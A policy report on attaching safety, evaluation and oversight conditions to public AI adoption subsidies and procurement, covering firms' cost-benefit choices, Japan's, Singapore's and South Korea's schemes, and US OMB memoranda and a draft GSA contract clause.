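# Safety and evaluation conditions on public AI adoption subsidies and procurement

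## How conditions attach to public money, and when firms accept them

Governments put public money into artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. They give firms adoption subsidies, such as grants, vouchers and tax relief, which lower the cost of starting to use AI, and they buy AI systems for their own departments, hospitals and armed forces. Both subsidies and purchases can carry conditions, which are things a recipient or supplier must do or avoid doing to get or keep the money. The question is whether a government can require safety practices in return for its AI money and still find firms willing to take it.

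A safety law binds every firm in its scope, but a condition on public money binds only the firms that accept it. A very strict condition may therefore protect nobody, because firms can refuse the money. Economists have studied how firms decide whether to accept conditions in tax relief, bank rescues and industrial policy (government support for chosen industries or technologies). Much less work exists on AI, so the argument has to rely on analogy with these cases.

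### The instruments

Six instruments matter here. They differ in when the government can insist on something and in who is able to check.

| Instrument | What the firm gets | When a condition can apply | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Money towards a project, after an application | Before the award, at each payment, and for a period afterwards | The agency that awards it |
| Voucher | A fixed sum or discount to spend with an approved supplier | Mostly before use, through the list of suppliers | The body that keeps the list |
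| Tax deduction | Lower taxable income, worth the deduction times the tax rate | When the firm files its return, or at a later audit | The tax authority, or an outside certifier |
| Tax credit | A lower tax bill, often by a percentage of what the firm spent | When the firm files its return, or at a later audit | The tax authority, or an outside certifier |
| Purchase contract | Payment for AI that the government itself uses | In the call for bids, at signing, and throughout the contract | The contracting officer |
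| Purchasing preference | Extra points or a reserved place when bidding | When officials score the bids | The officials who score them |

A contracting officer can ask for a demonstration before signing and inspect the system afterwards, but a tax official sees a line on a return, perhaps a year after the purchase, and probably knows little about AI. Governments can address this by requiring the firm to get a certificate from someone with more expertise. Japan did this in 2014 with an investment tax break that let firms choose between faster depreciation and a credit of 5 percent of their spending, later 4 percent. An industry association had to certify that new equipment would raise productivity by 1 percent a year over the previous version. For other projects, an accountant had to certify a projected return of at least 15 percent. The government did not check afterwards whether these gains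 had occurred, and *Claiming Tax Incentives* (Orihara and Suzuki, 2025) found no significant rise in productivity among claimants on average.

Governments can attach conditions to more money through procurement than through subsidies. The IMF's *Policy with a Purpose* (2024) puts public procurement at about $13 trillion a year worldwide, and at 20 to 40 percent of public spending in OECD countries, though AI accounts for only part of that. A supplier that rejects the terms of a purchase contract also loses the whole sale, whereas a firm that turns down a subsidy can still buy the same product without the discount.

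### Safety conditions, and who has to meet them

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it fails or how well its safeguards work. Before a retailer receives a grant for a customer-service chatbot, a tester could send the chatbot several hundred difficult refund requests and count how often it promises money the shop does not owe. Incident reporting is a duty to tell a named body about defined failures or harms within a set time. A clinic whose transcription system entered the wrong dose in a patient's notes might have three days to notify a regulator. Human oversight means that a person with the knowledge and authority to overrule the system reviews what it does. For example, a loan officer might read the file before a bank acts on an AI recommendation to refuse credit.

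It matters a great deal which firm has to meet a condition. Evaluation of the underlying system falls most naturally on the supplier, which knows how it built the system, can test it before release and can fix it. A ten-person bakery that has to evaluate a language model will either pay a consultant or skip the grant. Oversight falls most naturally on the firm using the system, which knows what job the system does, who could get hurt and what has gone wrong. Incident reporting needs both firms, because the user sees the failure and often only the supplier can find the cause.

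A subsidy paid to users can still carry a condition on suppliers. 中小企業庁's *『デジタル化・AI導入補助金2026』の概要* (2026), an overview from Japan's Small and Medium Enterprise Agency, describes a grant for small firms buying software, including AI. The firm applies together with a vendor, which must already have registered itself and its product with the scheme's administrators. For cybersecurity services, the scheme pays only for products on a list published by a public agency. The overview mentions no evaluation of the AI itself, but the administrators could require one as part of the existing registration process. The vendor would then pay for the test once and could spread the cost over all its customers. If few suppliers passed, however, buyers would hold money they could not spend. This was part of the trouble with British home-insulation vouchers that required certified installers.

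### Entry, ongoing and bonus conditions

Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023), in *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, define a condition fairly narrowly, as something the government asks for that the subsidy does not already reward and that the firm would normally count as a cost, such as training workers. Raising exports in return for an export subsidy does not count, because the subsidy already rewards it. By this test, requiring firms to log an AI system's failures is a condition, but requiring them to spend an AI grant on AI is not. Eligibility rules are harder to classify. A ceiling on the number of employees is not meant to change what firms do, but a rule that only firms with a tested system may apply works like a condition if it leads a firm to get its system tested.

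A firm must meet entry conditions before the government pays or signs anything, and ongoing conditions for as long as the money or the contract lasts. Japan's software grant has both. A firm that wants one of the larger awards in the ordinary track must adopt a plan to raise wages and announce it to its employees before applying. 中小企業デジタル化・ＡＩ導入支援事業事務局's *デジタル化・ＡＩ導入補助金２０２６ 公募要領（複数者連携デジタル化・ＡＩ導入枠）* (2026), which sets the rules for groups of firms, lets the administrators treat a recipient as having withdrawn from the scheme if it cancels one of several tools it bought before it has finished reporting on their effects. Until a revision in May 2026, such a cancellation automatically counted as withdrawal.

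Under a bonus condition, all recipients get a base amount and those that meet the condition get more. Mazzucato and Rodrik describe how the German state development bank KfW used one in its loans for energy-efficient buildings. Borrowers paid a low interest rate, and KfW then wrote off part of the debt according to how efficient the building turned out to be. In one schedule for renovations, the relief rose from 15 percent at the lowest grade to 30 percent at the highest. Demand was so high that KfW stopped taking applications in 2022 because they exceeded the available funds by more than €5 billion. But borrowers who met the higher standard also saved on running costs for decades, and an AI evaluation has no such obvious payoff for the firm that buys it.

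Someone also has to establish that the firm has met the condition. With self-attestation, the firm signs a statement that it has. With third-party certification, an independent body confirms it, as KfW required before writing off any debt. Self-attestation costs little at the start, but the firm's statement is only really checked later, if at all.

Mazzucato and Rodrik sort conditions along four dimensions: the behaviour a condition targets, whether its terms are fixed or negotiable, how the government and the firm share risks and rewards, and whether anyone can measure and monitor compliance. Safety practices belong under the target they call directionality, meaning that the government steers firms towards a social goal. (The other targets are access to the resulting products, profit-sharing and reinvestment of profits.) For the other three dimensions, the designer of an AI grant still has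 to decide whether a hospital and a hairdresser face the same test, who bears the loss if the software fails it after purchase, and what an inspector would look at to decide whether oversight took place.

Vishnu Venugopalan, reviewing the 2026 journal version of the typology for the Harvard Kennedy School, concludes from its cases that conditions work when they are clear, monitorable and enforced. That is plausible, but Mazzucato and Rodrik chose their cases to show variety and did not try to measure the conditions' effects.

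### The firm's choice

A simple rule captures most of what a firm has to weigh. Let *s* be the value of the subsidy and *c* the compliance cost, which is what the firm spends in money, staff time and delay to meet the condition and prove it. Let *p* be the chance that the government later decides the firm broke the terms and demands its money back (a clawback), and let *L* be what the firm loses if that happens. The firm joins if

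*s* > *c* + *pL*.

Suppose a firm wants an AI scheduling tool that costs $40,000, and a grant covers half, so *s* is $20,000. An outside evaluation costs $6,000, including staff time. The firm puts the chance of a clawback at 5 percent and the loss at $30,000 (the grant itself plus $10,000 in legal fees and penalties), so the expected loss, *pL*, is $1,500. The terms cost $7,500 in all, so the firm joins and expects to come out $12,500 ahead.

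A smaller firm that needs a $10,000 version of the tool would get a $5,000 grant, but the evaluation still costs $6,000, so the firm declines even if it sees no risk of clawback. Under a bonus condition, the government might instead pay 30 percent of the price to every firm and another 20 percent to firms that do the evaluation. The smaller firm then takes its $3,000 and skips the evaluation. The larger firm does the evaluation, because it gets an extra $8,000 for $6,000 of work and a little added risk. Uptake, the share of eligible firms that join, stays high, but some of the firms that join do not evaluate the tool.

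The term *pL* can matter more than it first appears to. In 2020 the US government's Paycheck Protection Program offered small businesses loans at 1 percent interest and forgave them if the firm spent the money mainly on wages. Applicants had to certify that they needed the loan. *Indirect Costs of Government Aid and Intermediary Supply Effects* (Balyuk, Prabhala and Puri, 2020) found that more than 100 listed firms received the money and then returned it unused. Their share prices rose by about 3 percent on the news. Having to repay with interest was not much of a threat, since the rate was low and the firms were returning the money anyway. The paper attributes the returns to fear of an audit. Officials had singled out listed companies for scrutiny, the standard of need was subjective, and there was no safe harbour defining compliance. Some of the firms may have concluded that they did not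 qualify, in which case the condition worked as intended. But the investors' reaction suggests that the prospect of scrutiny was itself costly.

In the invented example, suppose the evaluation rule is so vague that the first firm raises its estimate of *p* to 40 percent and of *L* to $40,000. The expected loss rises to $16,000 and the total cost of the terms to $22,000, so the firm declines the grant even though the safety standard is no stricter.

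The rule also assumes that firms know about the money and work out whether it is worth taking, and many do not. *The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity* (Zwick, 2021) examined 1.2 million cases in which US firms with a tax loss could have claimed an immediate refund of earlier taxes. Firms claimed it in only 37 percent of them. Most of the others gained nothing by waiting, and many gave up more than 30 percent of the refund's value. Clients of certified accountants were about 7 percentage points more likely to claim than clients of unlicensed preparers. In China, *Cash on the Table?* (Cui, Hicks and Xing) found that firms left a tax break unclaimed on over 80 percent of eligible investments. In Japan, 18.8 percent of firms surveyed by Orihara and Suzuki had ever used a 2014 tax break, though some of the firms surveyed may have bought nothing eligible.

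None of these schemes asked for anything as demanding as a safety evaluation. So low uptake of an AI subsidy with conditions would not show that the conditions drove firms away, unless we also knew how many firms would have taken the same money without them.

### Uptake and adoption

Uptake is the share of firms that take a scheme's money, while adoption is the share that use AI, with or without public money. The two can diverge because some firms would adopt AI anyway, some would adopt it only if paid, and either kind may refuse the scheme's terms.

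In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, 60 would buy the tool without a grant and 40 would buy it only with one. If the grant has no conditions and every firm takes it, all 100 adopt the tool and none is required to have safeguards. Suppose the government then adds a condition, and 20 firms of each kind turn down the grant because of it.

| | No grant | Grant without conditions | Grant with a safety condition |
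|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in the scheme | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Firms using AI | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| Using AI with the required safeguards | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Using AI with no required safeguards | 60 | 100 | 20 |

The condition reduces the number of firms taking the subsidy by 40 and the number adopting the tool by 20. Of the 40 firms that stay out, 20 never buy the tool, which sets back any productivity goal the subsidy had but means they cannot have an AI accident. The other 20 buy it without the subsidy, which reduces safety because the condition does not bind them. The scheme's records will not show which firms belong to which group.

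Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the scheme, and a safety condition changes what one should count. Of the 60 firms inside, 40 would have bought the tool without help, so an economist judging an adoption subsidy would call the money spent on them wasted. Orihara and Suzuki give reason to think this waste is common. They found that firms with easy access to finance claimed Japan's tax break more often but did not invest more as a result, while firms short of finance did. With a safety condition attached, though, the 40 firms' evaluations are additional even though their purchases are not, unless they would have run the evaluations anyway. The safeguard is still expensive, since the government pays $20,000 for a practice that costs the firm $7,500, including risk.

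Conditions also more easily deter firms that would adopt only with a subsidy. The subsidy must cover both their compliance costs and the gap between the tool's price and what it is worth to them. If a $40,000 tool is worth $30,000 to a firm, the $12,500 left from the grant after compliance costs closes the gap. If compliance costs rise by $3,000, the remaining $9,500 is too little, and the firm neither joins nor adopts. A firm that values the tool at $45,000, and would buy it without a subsidy, still takes the grant. If firms are otherwise alike, tougher terms therefore first exclude those whose adoption the subsidy was meant to bring about.

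Firms sometimes refuse the money. During the 2008–09 financial crisis, the US government offered banks capital through the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) and limited executive pay at those that accepted. Hayward (2012) reports a study of 263 listed banks approved for the money, of which 35 turned it down. Banks with higher-paid chief executives were more likely to refuse. The banks that refused lent just as much afterwards as those that accepted. Brian Cadman, one of the researchers, argued in the University of Utah's *New study finds TARP recipients succeed despite exec pay limits* that the limits led to a more efficient use of the funds. In terms of the rule, the banks that refused had a low *s*, because they hardly needed the capital, and a high *c*, because their executives had more to lose.

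This pattern was a good result for a bank rescue but would be a bad one for AI safety, because the firms that least need a subsidy may well be the ones using AI most, and they would keep using it outside the scheme.

### Conditions as a filter

Conditions can also favour firms that are good at paperwork. In *The costs of conditionality*, Schmitz, Seidl and Wuttke (2025) studied the EU's Important Projects of Common European Interest, which let member states subsidise industrial projects that EU rules would otherwise forbid. The ten approved by the time of the study involved €37.2 billion in aid and 247 companies. Drawing on 18 interviews and official documents, they identify three problems with the conditions: they can defeat the policy's own purpose, favour firms with more administrative capacity, and lead firms to find workarounds. Schmitz reports in *Industrial Policy Conditionality* that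 approval has often taken four to five years, and that some firms keep their projects just under €50 million, the size at which clawback rules apply. Schmitz adds that requiring a project to go beyond the global state of the art can shut out a chipmaker like TSMC, which has strategic reasons not to build a plant in Europe more advanced than its plants in Taiwan.

Schmitz advises governments to rely less on rigid tests at the start, and more on milestones and later evaluation, the less certain a technology is. This seems to apply to AI. A supplier may replace the model inside a product several times during a grant, so an evaluation before payment may cover a version that the firm soon stops using. But later checks move the burden from *c* to *pL*, and the returned pandemic loans suggest that firms dislike them when they cannot tell what an auditor will look for.

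The best compromise is probably a later check with a narrow requirement, such as reporting specified failures to a named body within a set number of days. Human oversight is harder to require in such specific terms. A rule that a named person must approve every refusal of credit is easy to audit, but an employee can satisfy it by clicking "approve" without reading the case.

Another option is to let firms choose how to comply, for instance through either an outside evaluation or a human review of each decision. A small firm could then pick whichever is cheaper. Peter Reid, also writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, considers this approach promising, but it is recent and there is little evidence yet on how well it works.

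## AI adoption subsidies in Singapore and Korea

Singapore and South Korea both subsidise firms that adopt AI. Singapore offers a tax deduction and grants towards the price of approved products. South Korea offers vouchers, and since July 2026 it has also favoured AI products in public procurement. Officials in both countries check claims mainly to confirm that the product contains AI and that the expense is genuine, and very little of this money depends on whether the AI is safe.

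### Singapore's tax deduction

Singapore created the Enterprise Innovation Scheme (EIS) in its 2023 budget to give businesses extra tax relief for research, training and intellectual property. The 2026 budget added AI adoption for the 2027 and 2028 years of assessment. In a year of assessment, the government taxes income from a business's previous financial year, so most firms' first claims cover spending in 2026. Singapore's tax authority, IRAS, lets a business deduct 400 percent of the first S$50,000 it spends on AI for each of these years of assessment.

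A business can normally deduct the full cost of a software subscription, so Singapore's 400 percent deduction adds 300 percent of the cost. At the corporate tax rate of 17 percent, a firm that spends S$50,000 saves S$34,000 in tax, of which it would have saved S$8,500 without the scheme. The subsidy is therefore S$25,500, or 51 percent of the price, provided the firm has enough taxable profit to use the deduction. If the spending counts as capital and ordinary tax rules would allow no deduction, the subsidy is the full S$34,000.

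A firm without taxable profit gets no immediate benefit. For the scheme's other activities, a business can convert up to S$100,000 of annual spending into cash at a rate of 20 percent, but IRAS does not offer this option for AI. How much a safety condition could demand therefore depends on whether the firm is profitable. A loss-making start-up gains so little from the deduction that even a cheap condition would probably deter it from claiming. A profitable firm that spends the full S$50,000 on AI could also pay several thousand dollars for compliance and still have a substantial net gain.

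IRAS defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A chatbot would qualify, as would a program that forecasts a shop's stock needs. Businesses can also claim for services that help them develop, deploy, operate or maintain AI, such as consultancy and training. They cannot claim for servers or other hardware, or for spending already covered by a government grant. If an invoice covers both AI and other items, the business must separate the two amounts, but it may split the total on a reasonable basis if it cannot find evidence of the exact shares.

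Businesses do not need advance approval for the purchase. A company enters the deduction in the EIS section of its tax return, due by 30 November, while sole proprietors and partnerships file by 18 April and send the details through an online service. Claimants attest to their own eligibility and can be audited. IRAS's most explicit evidence rules cover the cash payouts. A business that takes cash must have employed at least three full-time local staff for six months, keep its invoices and agreements for seven years, and repay the money if an audit finds that it did not qualify. AI spending cannot be converted into cash, so AI claims are subject to the general tax rules for records and audits.

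IRAS lists no safety, testing or governance condition for the AI deduction. A recruiter that buys an untested tool for ranking job applicants can deduct as much of the price as one that first checks the tool for bias.

The deduction may still pay for some safety work. IRAS lets businesses claim for "system engineering and compliance service", and an outside evaluation of an AI system would probably qualify. For a profitable firm that has not yet reached the S$50,000 limit, the tax saving would then cover 68 percent of the evaluator's fee. A firm that has already spent S$50,000 on software would get only the ordinary deduction for the evaluation. Singapore could fix this by giving evaluations a separate limit, which would in effect be a bonus condition.

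Singapore attaches stricter terms to tax relief elsewhere in the EIS. Training fees qualify only if a state skills agency funds the course and it fits a national skills framework. A polytechnic or another approved partner must validate a joint innovation project and issue the invoice. A business that claims for registering a patent must keep the patent for a year or face a clawback. A tax official can settle each claim by checking a list, an invoice or a date, without understanding the technology. An AI safety condition could work the same way, for instance by limiting the extra deduction to products on a list of tested systems.

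Some AI projects can already use one of those stricter routes. From the 2027 year of assessment, the approved partners include a government-backed AI centre for manufacturing. A manufacturer that develops a system with the centre can claim a 400 percent deduction on up to S$50,000 under the innovation item. The centre has to validate that the project counts as innovation, which does not establish that the resulting system is safe. But its engineers see the system before the firm claims the deduction, whereas nobody has to see the system when a firm buys a subscription.

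### Singapore's grants for pre-approved products

The Singapore Ministry of Finance's *Annex C-1*, which accompanied the 2026 budget, announces that the Productivity Solutions Grant will cover a wider range of AI tools. This grant helps businesses pay for IT products and equipment that the government has approved in advance. The government therefore vets the vendor and its product, as in Japan's software grant. The US government similarly paid hospitals to adopt certified health records software.

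The annex does not make AI safety part of the approval or mention AI Verify, a set of tests and software tools that Singapore's government developed to help companies check their AI systems for problems such as bias. Connecting the two looks fairly easy in principle, since a vendor could submit its test results when it applies for approval. But the results would provide less information about how a particular customer uses the product. For example, a chatbot that reliably gives a shop's opening hours may be dangerous when a pharmacy uses it to answer questions about doses.

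The tax deduction also limits what Singapore could demand through the grant. A vendor that objected to a safety test could stay off the approved list and still sell to profitable firms, which would lose the grant but could claim the deduction on the whole price. A test required only for the grant would most affect firms with little or no taxable profit. To reach profitable firms, the government would have to require the test for the deduction too.

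In the same budget, Singapore did tie one AI benefit to training. Singaporeans who take selected AI courses will get six months of free access to premium AI tools. A similar rule for firms could require them to train at least one employee to supervise an AI system before claiming the deduction. Attendance is easy to document, though it does not guarantee that the employee will later catch the system's mistakes.

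### How Korea's AI voucher works

South Korea launched its AI Voucher Programme in 2020, with two aims: to help smaller firms adopt AI and to create customers for Korean AI developers. The Ministry of Science and ICT oversees the programme, and the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA) runs it. The OECD describes how a typical project proceeds:

1. An AI supplier registers on NIPA's online platform.
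2. A firm that wants to use AI chooses a registered supplier, and the two form a consortium. NIPA recommends suppliers to firms that cannot find one.
3. The consortium applies. In the main track, NIPA judges whether the firm is ready for the project and committed to digital upgrading, and it reviews the budget in detail.
4. The supplier delivers the system over about seven months, while NIPA monitors progress.
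5. The supplier asks NIPA to reimburse the government's share of the cost, and NIPA tracks the results.

The Korean government pays up to 80 percent of the cost for small and medium-sized firms and up to 70 percent for mid-sized ones, usually capped at 200 million won (about $138,500). Firms can contribute part of their share in kind, which can reduce their cash payment to 2–5 percent of the project cost. In a project costing 250 million won, the government might pay 200 million and the firm as little as 5 million in cash. A firm paying so little could accept a fairly costly condition and still benefit, although a small business would feel the loss of staff time to paperwork.

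NIPA could impose a safety requirement at several stages. It could test products when suppliers register or require the consortium to submit an evaluation plan. It could also withhold the reimbursement until someone has tested the installed system, which would give the supplier a strong reason to cooperate. The OECD describes the registered products as "pre-validated" but does not describe an AI safety test at any of these stages.

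Some tracks of the programme impose substantial conditions for purposes other than safety. Consortia in the semiconductor track can receive up to 230 million won, but they must include a Korean maker of AI chips and a cloud provider. In the global track, suppliers with overseas customers must show verified contracts and produce internationally recognised results, such as a certification, a clinical trial or a pilot. The results requirement comes closest to requiring an evaluation, since a clinical trial of a diagnostic tool would produce evidence about safety. But the government's purpose is to help Korean firms export, and a supplier can meet this requirement with a pilot that shows only that the product works.

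In the micro-business track, the supplier applies on behalf of at least ten very small businesses, delivers a complete package including hardware, and pays the private share of the cost, so the shops and sole traders pay none of it. The supplier could pay for a safety test in the same way.

Suppliers have joined the register readily. Their number rose from 553 in 2020 to more than 2,000 in 2023, when NIPA funded 251 projects. With about eight registered suppliers for every project, Korea would probably still have enough if a tougher entry test excluded some of them. Some buyers may have few options, though. For example, only a handful of the 2,000 may sell what a small hospital needs.

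The number of projects reached 350 in 2022, and NIPA expected to select only about 130 in 2025. The government cut the budget from 98 billion won to 27.6 billion over the same period, so the drop is not evidence that firms had lost interest. It judged that the programme had largely created the intended market, and it wanted to spend more on other AI projects, including large foundation models. If more firms apply than NIPA's fixed budget can fund, others take the place of those that refuse a safety condition, and the number of projects stays the same. Firms do not compete for Singapore's deduction, so every firm that refused a condition there would reduce total uptake.

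### What the voucher achieved

The OECD summarises an evaluation by the Gyeonggi Research Institute, a Korean policy institute. The institute matched voucher recipients with a database of companies that have their own research and development laboratories. The data included employment from 2015 to 2024 and sales from as early as 2001. The institute estimated the voucher's effect with a difference-in-differences method, which subtracts the change among other firms from the change among recipients over the same period.

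Recipients' sales grew by around 30 percent relative to other firms, and their employment rose by about 6 percentage points. Both effects lasted at least three years. Productivity improved only after one or two years, and the gains were concentrated in non-manufacturing sectors such as services and distribution.

A 30 percent rise in sales is a lot to expect from a seven-month software project. The researchers acknowledge that early adopters tend to be more innovative already. Their models account for lasting differences between firms and for events that affect all firms in the same year, which the OECD considers reduces the problem. But the models cannot remove a difference that appears just as a firm applies. For example, a delivery company that has recently won a large customer may want AI to handle the extra orders, and its sales would have risen without the voucher. NIPA also selects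 firms partly for their readiness, which makes such cases more likely. The voucher plausibly raised sales, but its effect may well be much smaller than 30 percent.

Companies with research laboratories are also unusual, so the results provide little evidence about restaurants or small clinics, whose owners would probably find a safety evaluation hardest to arrange.

NIPA's own monitoring of more than 1,000 supported firms shows even larger improvements. Average reported productivity gains rose from 37.6 percent for 2020 to 45 percent for 2023, and defect rates fell by more than 40 percent in every year. NIPA also counted 864 new full-time jobs by 2023. The government budgeted 283.9 billion won over those four years, or roughly 330 million won per job, although job creation was not the programme's main aim. The OECD describes no comparison group for these figures, so they may include improvements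 that would have happened anyway and deserve much less weight than the institute's study.

Both assessments measure business results. A factory's defect rate, for example, does not show how often an AI system misled a customer or exposed private data. The programme has put AI into more than 1,000 workplaces, and a duty to report such failures to NIPA for a year after installation would have produced a useful record at modest cost.

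### Korea's priority for AI products in public purchasing

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. An amendment requires public bodies to give priority consideration to AI products and services when making purchases. Asia Business Daily reported in December 2025, when parliament passed the amendment, that the public sector was meant to stimulate the AI industry. The government approved the detailed rules on 14 July 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026), and they took effect a week later.

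*AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a note on the draft decree by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, describes two ways a supplier can qualify for this priority. Korea's AI and software industry association can confirm that a product uses AI technology, or the science ministry can add the product by public notice. Neither route requires a safety certificate or an impact assessment.

The association takes the applications, and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards and testing body, carries out the technical review. The process takes at most 45 days. Reviewers check whether a product really learns or infers and how much the AI contributes to what it does (곽, 2026, *라온시큐어 '원쉴드', AI 제품·서비스 확인서 획득*). OneShield, which passed in October, blocks malicious prompts and stops employees from leaking personal data to chatbots. Although it is a security product, the confirmation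 covers only its use of AI.

When the Korean company 42Maru applied for confirmation of a language model and a document-search product, TTA examined documents, watched a demonstration and inspected the products on site (이, 2026, *포티투마루, 정부 공인 AI 제품·서비스로 공공 진출 탄력*). It checked that the AI ran, produced results and worked with other systems. 42Maru had already obtained separate certificates of trustworthiness for the language model. A supplier in Korea can thus get the purchasing preference without a safety-related certificate.

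Confirmation gives suppliers 1.5 bonus points on the technical score in some bidding reviews and looser requirements for past deliveries, according to a seminar report by 이 (2026), *AI 공공조달 문턱 낮아졌지만…"납품 후 책임까지 따져야"*. One common type of contract now requires only two competing suppliers instead of three. Confirmation also replaces some of the technical evidence that suppliers would otherwise have to provide. At the seminar, the lawyer 방석호 (Bang Seok-ho) warned that confirmation is quite different from verification and does not guarantee that an AI product is safe or reliable.

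The Act favours safety evidence in riskier uses. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's (2026) list of the amended Act's articles includes one on certifying AI as safe and trustworthy (Article 30) and one on assessing the impact of "high-impact" AI (Article 35). Under the original text of these articles, a public body that wants to use high-impact AI should give priority consideration to products with a certificate or an impact assessment. High-impact AI includes systems that assess school pupils or help decide who receives a public service, according to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*. For an ordinary document-search tool, the supplier needs to prove only that the tool uses AI. Because the bonus points and looser bidding rules come with confirmation that a product uses AI, suppliers have a clearer commercial reason to get that confirmation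 than to prove the product is safe.

In Korea, an official responsible for an AI purchase that causes a loss does not have to compensate the institution unless there was intent or gross negligence, according to Digital Today's report on the draft decree. This protection makes sense because officials are rarely blamed for choosing a familiar product, and fear of personal liability could stop public bodies from trying anything new. But it also weakens officials' motive to ask suppliers for test results. Korea could have limited the protection to officials who obtained a certificate or an evaluation before buying. Officials would then have wanted the evidence to protect themselves, and suppliers would have had to produce it.

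Companies have received confirmations since at least September 2026, but individual suppliers' announcements do not show how many applied, how many failed or whether public bodies bought more AI as a result. According to 이 (2026), in *조달청, AI제품 공공조달 진입로 확대*, Korea's procurement agency plans to add an AI category to its scheme for "excellent products", which get easier access to public buyers. Sales of all excellent and innovative products were 5.5 trillion won in 2025, or 7.9 percent of the 69 trillion won of goods and services counted. Only part of that was AI, but the total was about 200 times the voucher programme's budget for the same year, so a safety requirement on purchasing could influence far more suppliers than one on the vouchers.

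### Who has to prove what

The two countries divide the burden of proof differently:

| Scheme | Who provides the proof | What they have to show | Who checks, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's AI deduction | The buyer | That it spent the money on AI for its business | IRAS, if it audits the claim |
| Singapore's Productivity Solutions Grant | Mainly the vendor | That the product deserves approval | The government, before the sale |
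| Korea's AI voucher | The buyer and the supplier together | That the buyer is ready and the budget is sound | NIPA, before and during the project |
| Korea's purchasing priority | The supplier | That the product really uses AI | TTA and the industry association, before the supplier bids |

Singapore's deduction puts the burden on the firm least able to judge an AI system, but requires very little of it. Under Korea's confirmation, the supplier carries the burden before bidding starts. TTA's reviewers already visit the supplier and watch the product run, so they could add some safety tests at fairly low extra cost. Suppliers would probably accept the tests if the preference were worth enough to them, though Korea has not tried this.

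Requiring proof that a product uses AI is a sensible protection against suppliers who relabel ordinary software as AI, but it is not a condition by Mazzucato and Rodrik's definition. We therefore cannot use either country's experience with this kind of check to estimate how many firms would accept a demanding safety condition.

Korea has less need than Singapore to put safety duties into its subsidies, because the AI Basic Act imposes some of them directly, whether or not a supplier accepts vouchers. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, advises American companies to assess compliance before they launch in Korea, especially if they sell generative or high-impact AI. Singapore has relied mostly on voluntary guidance, so a safety condition on its deduction would add more.

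Neither the Korean confirmation nor a product approval in Singapore settles what happens when the product changes. TTA confirmed only version 1.1 of 42Maru's language model and version 1.3 of its search product. Bang argued that a one-off inspection cannot be enough for AI, and that the contract should state who pays for updates and who is responsible if an update lets an attacker in. A public buyer can write such terms into its contract and enforce them while the contract lasts, but IRAS has no contract with the company whose software a taxpayer has bought.

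## US federal rules for buying AI

Two sets of rules govern how the US federal government buys AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issues memoranda on how agencies must test and supervise AI. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from. In October 2026, it began adding clause 552.239-7001 to contracts for large language models (LLMs). Suppliers sign only the clause, but the memoranda largely determine whether agencies use the rights it gives the government.

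### What the budget office requires of agencies

OMB issued M-24-10, on how agencies use AI, in March 2024, and M-24-18, on how they buy it, later that year. In April 2025, after the change of administration, OMB replaced them with M-25-21 and M-25-22. The new memoranda push agencies harder to adopt AI quickly but keep most of the earlier safeguards. The strictest safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. This would include a model that scores disability claims if officials relied mainly on the score, but not a chatbot that looks up office opening hours.

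An agency using high-impact AI must follow seven minimum practices under M-25-21:

- test the system before using it, in a way that reflects its real use
- write an impact assessment, which someone outside the project reviews
- monitor the system for declining performance and unexpected harm
- train the people who operate it
- make sure a human can oversee the system and intervene
- give people affected by a decision a way to appeal
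- ask users and the public for feedback.

An agency can train its staff and hear appeals without much help from the supplier, but testing is harder if the supplier controls access to the system. If the agency cannot see the model or its code, OMB lets it test the system by sending queries and checking the answers.

Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system. The officer must conclude in writing that the practice would raise the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, and must report the waiver to OMB. The agency must also publish a summary. This check is fairly weak because the same official is responsible for promoting AI within the agency.

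Evidence on compliance comes mostly from the agencies themselves, which publish annual inventories of their AI uses. The Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, reported in December 2023 that 15 of 20 agencies' inventories contained incomplete or inaccurate data. A year later, agencies listed more than 1,700 uses, and about 200 uses that affected rights or safety had received extensions of up to a year to comply. Before that year ended, M-25-21 moved the deadline to April 2026. An agency with an extension could therefore run a consequential system for two years after OMB first announced the practices without meeting all of them. An agency can also truthfully report in its inventory that it tested a system even if the test was poor.

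M-25-22 extends some of these duties to suppliers. It directs agencies to bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and to include in high-impact contracts terms that let the agency carry out the minimum practices. In December 2025 OMB added M-26-04, which implements an executive order requiring agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. This last requirement caused much of the trouble with GSA's clause.

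### The March and June drafts

GSA published its first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026 as part of a planned update to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. It gave companies two weeks to comment. On 19 March, after requests from industry, it extended the deadline to 3 April and removed the clause from the update, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

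GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required contracting officers to insert the clause in every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". The law firm Jenner & Block pointed out in *AI for GSA Contractors* that the clause also covered AI that a contractor merely used while doing its work. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that the AI provider behind its tool complied with every provision. A company of that size usually buys model access on the provider's standard terms and has little power to change them.

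Some of the draft's terms would have reduced safeguards. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* describes an irrevocable licence for the government to use AI systems for "any lawful" purpose. The Pentagon was making a similar demand of Anthropic. The draft would also have barred systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". For example, a supplier whose filters blocked requests to identify protesters from photographs would have had to lift the block for any lawful government use, although the draft did not require it to retrain the model.

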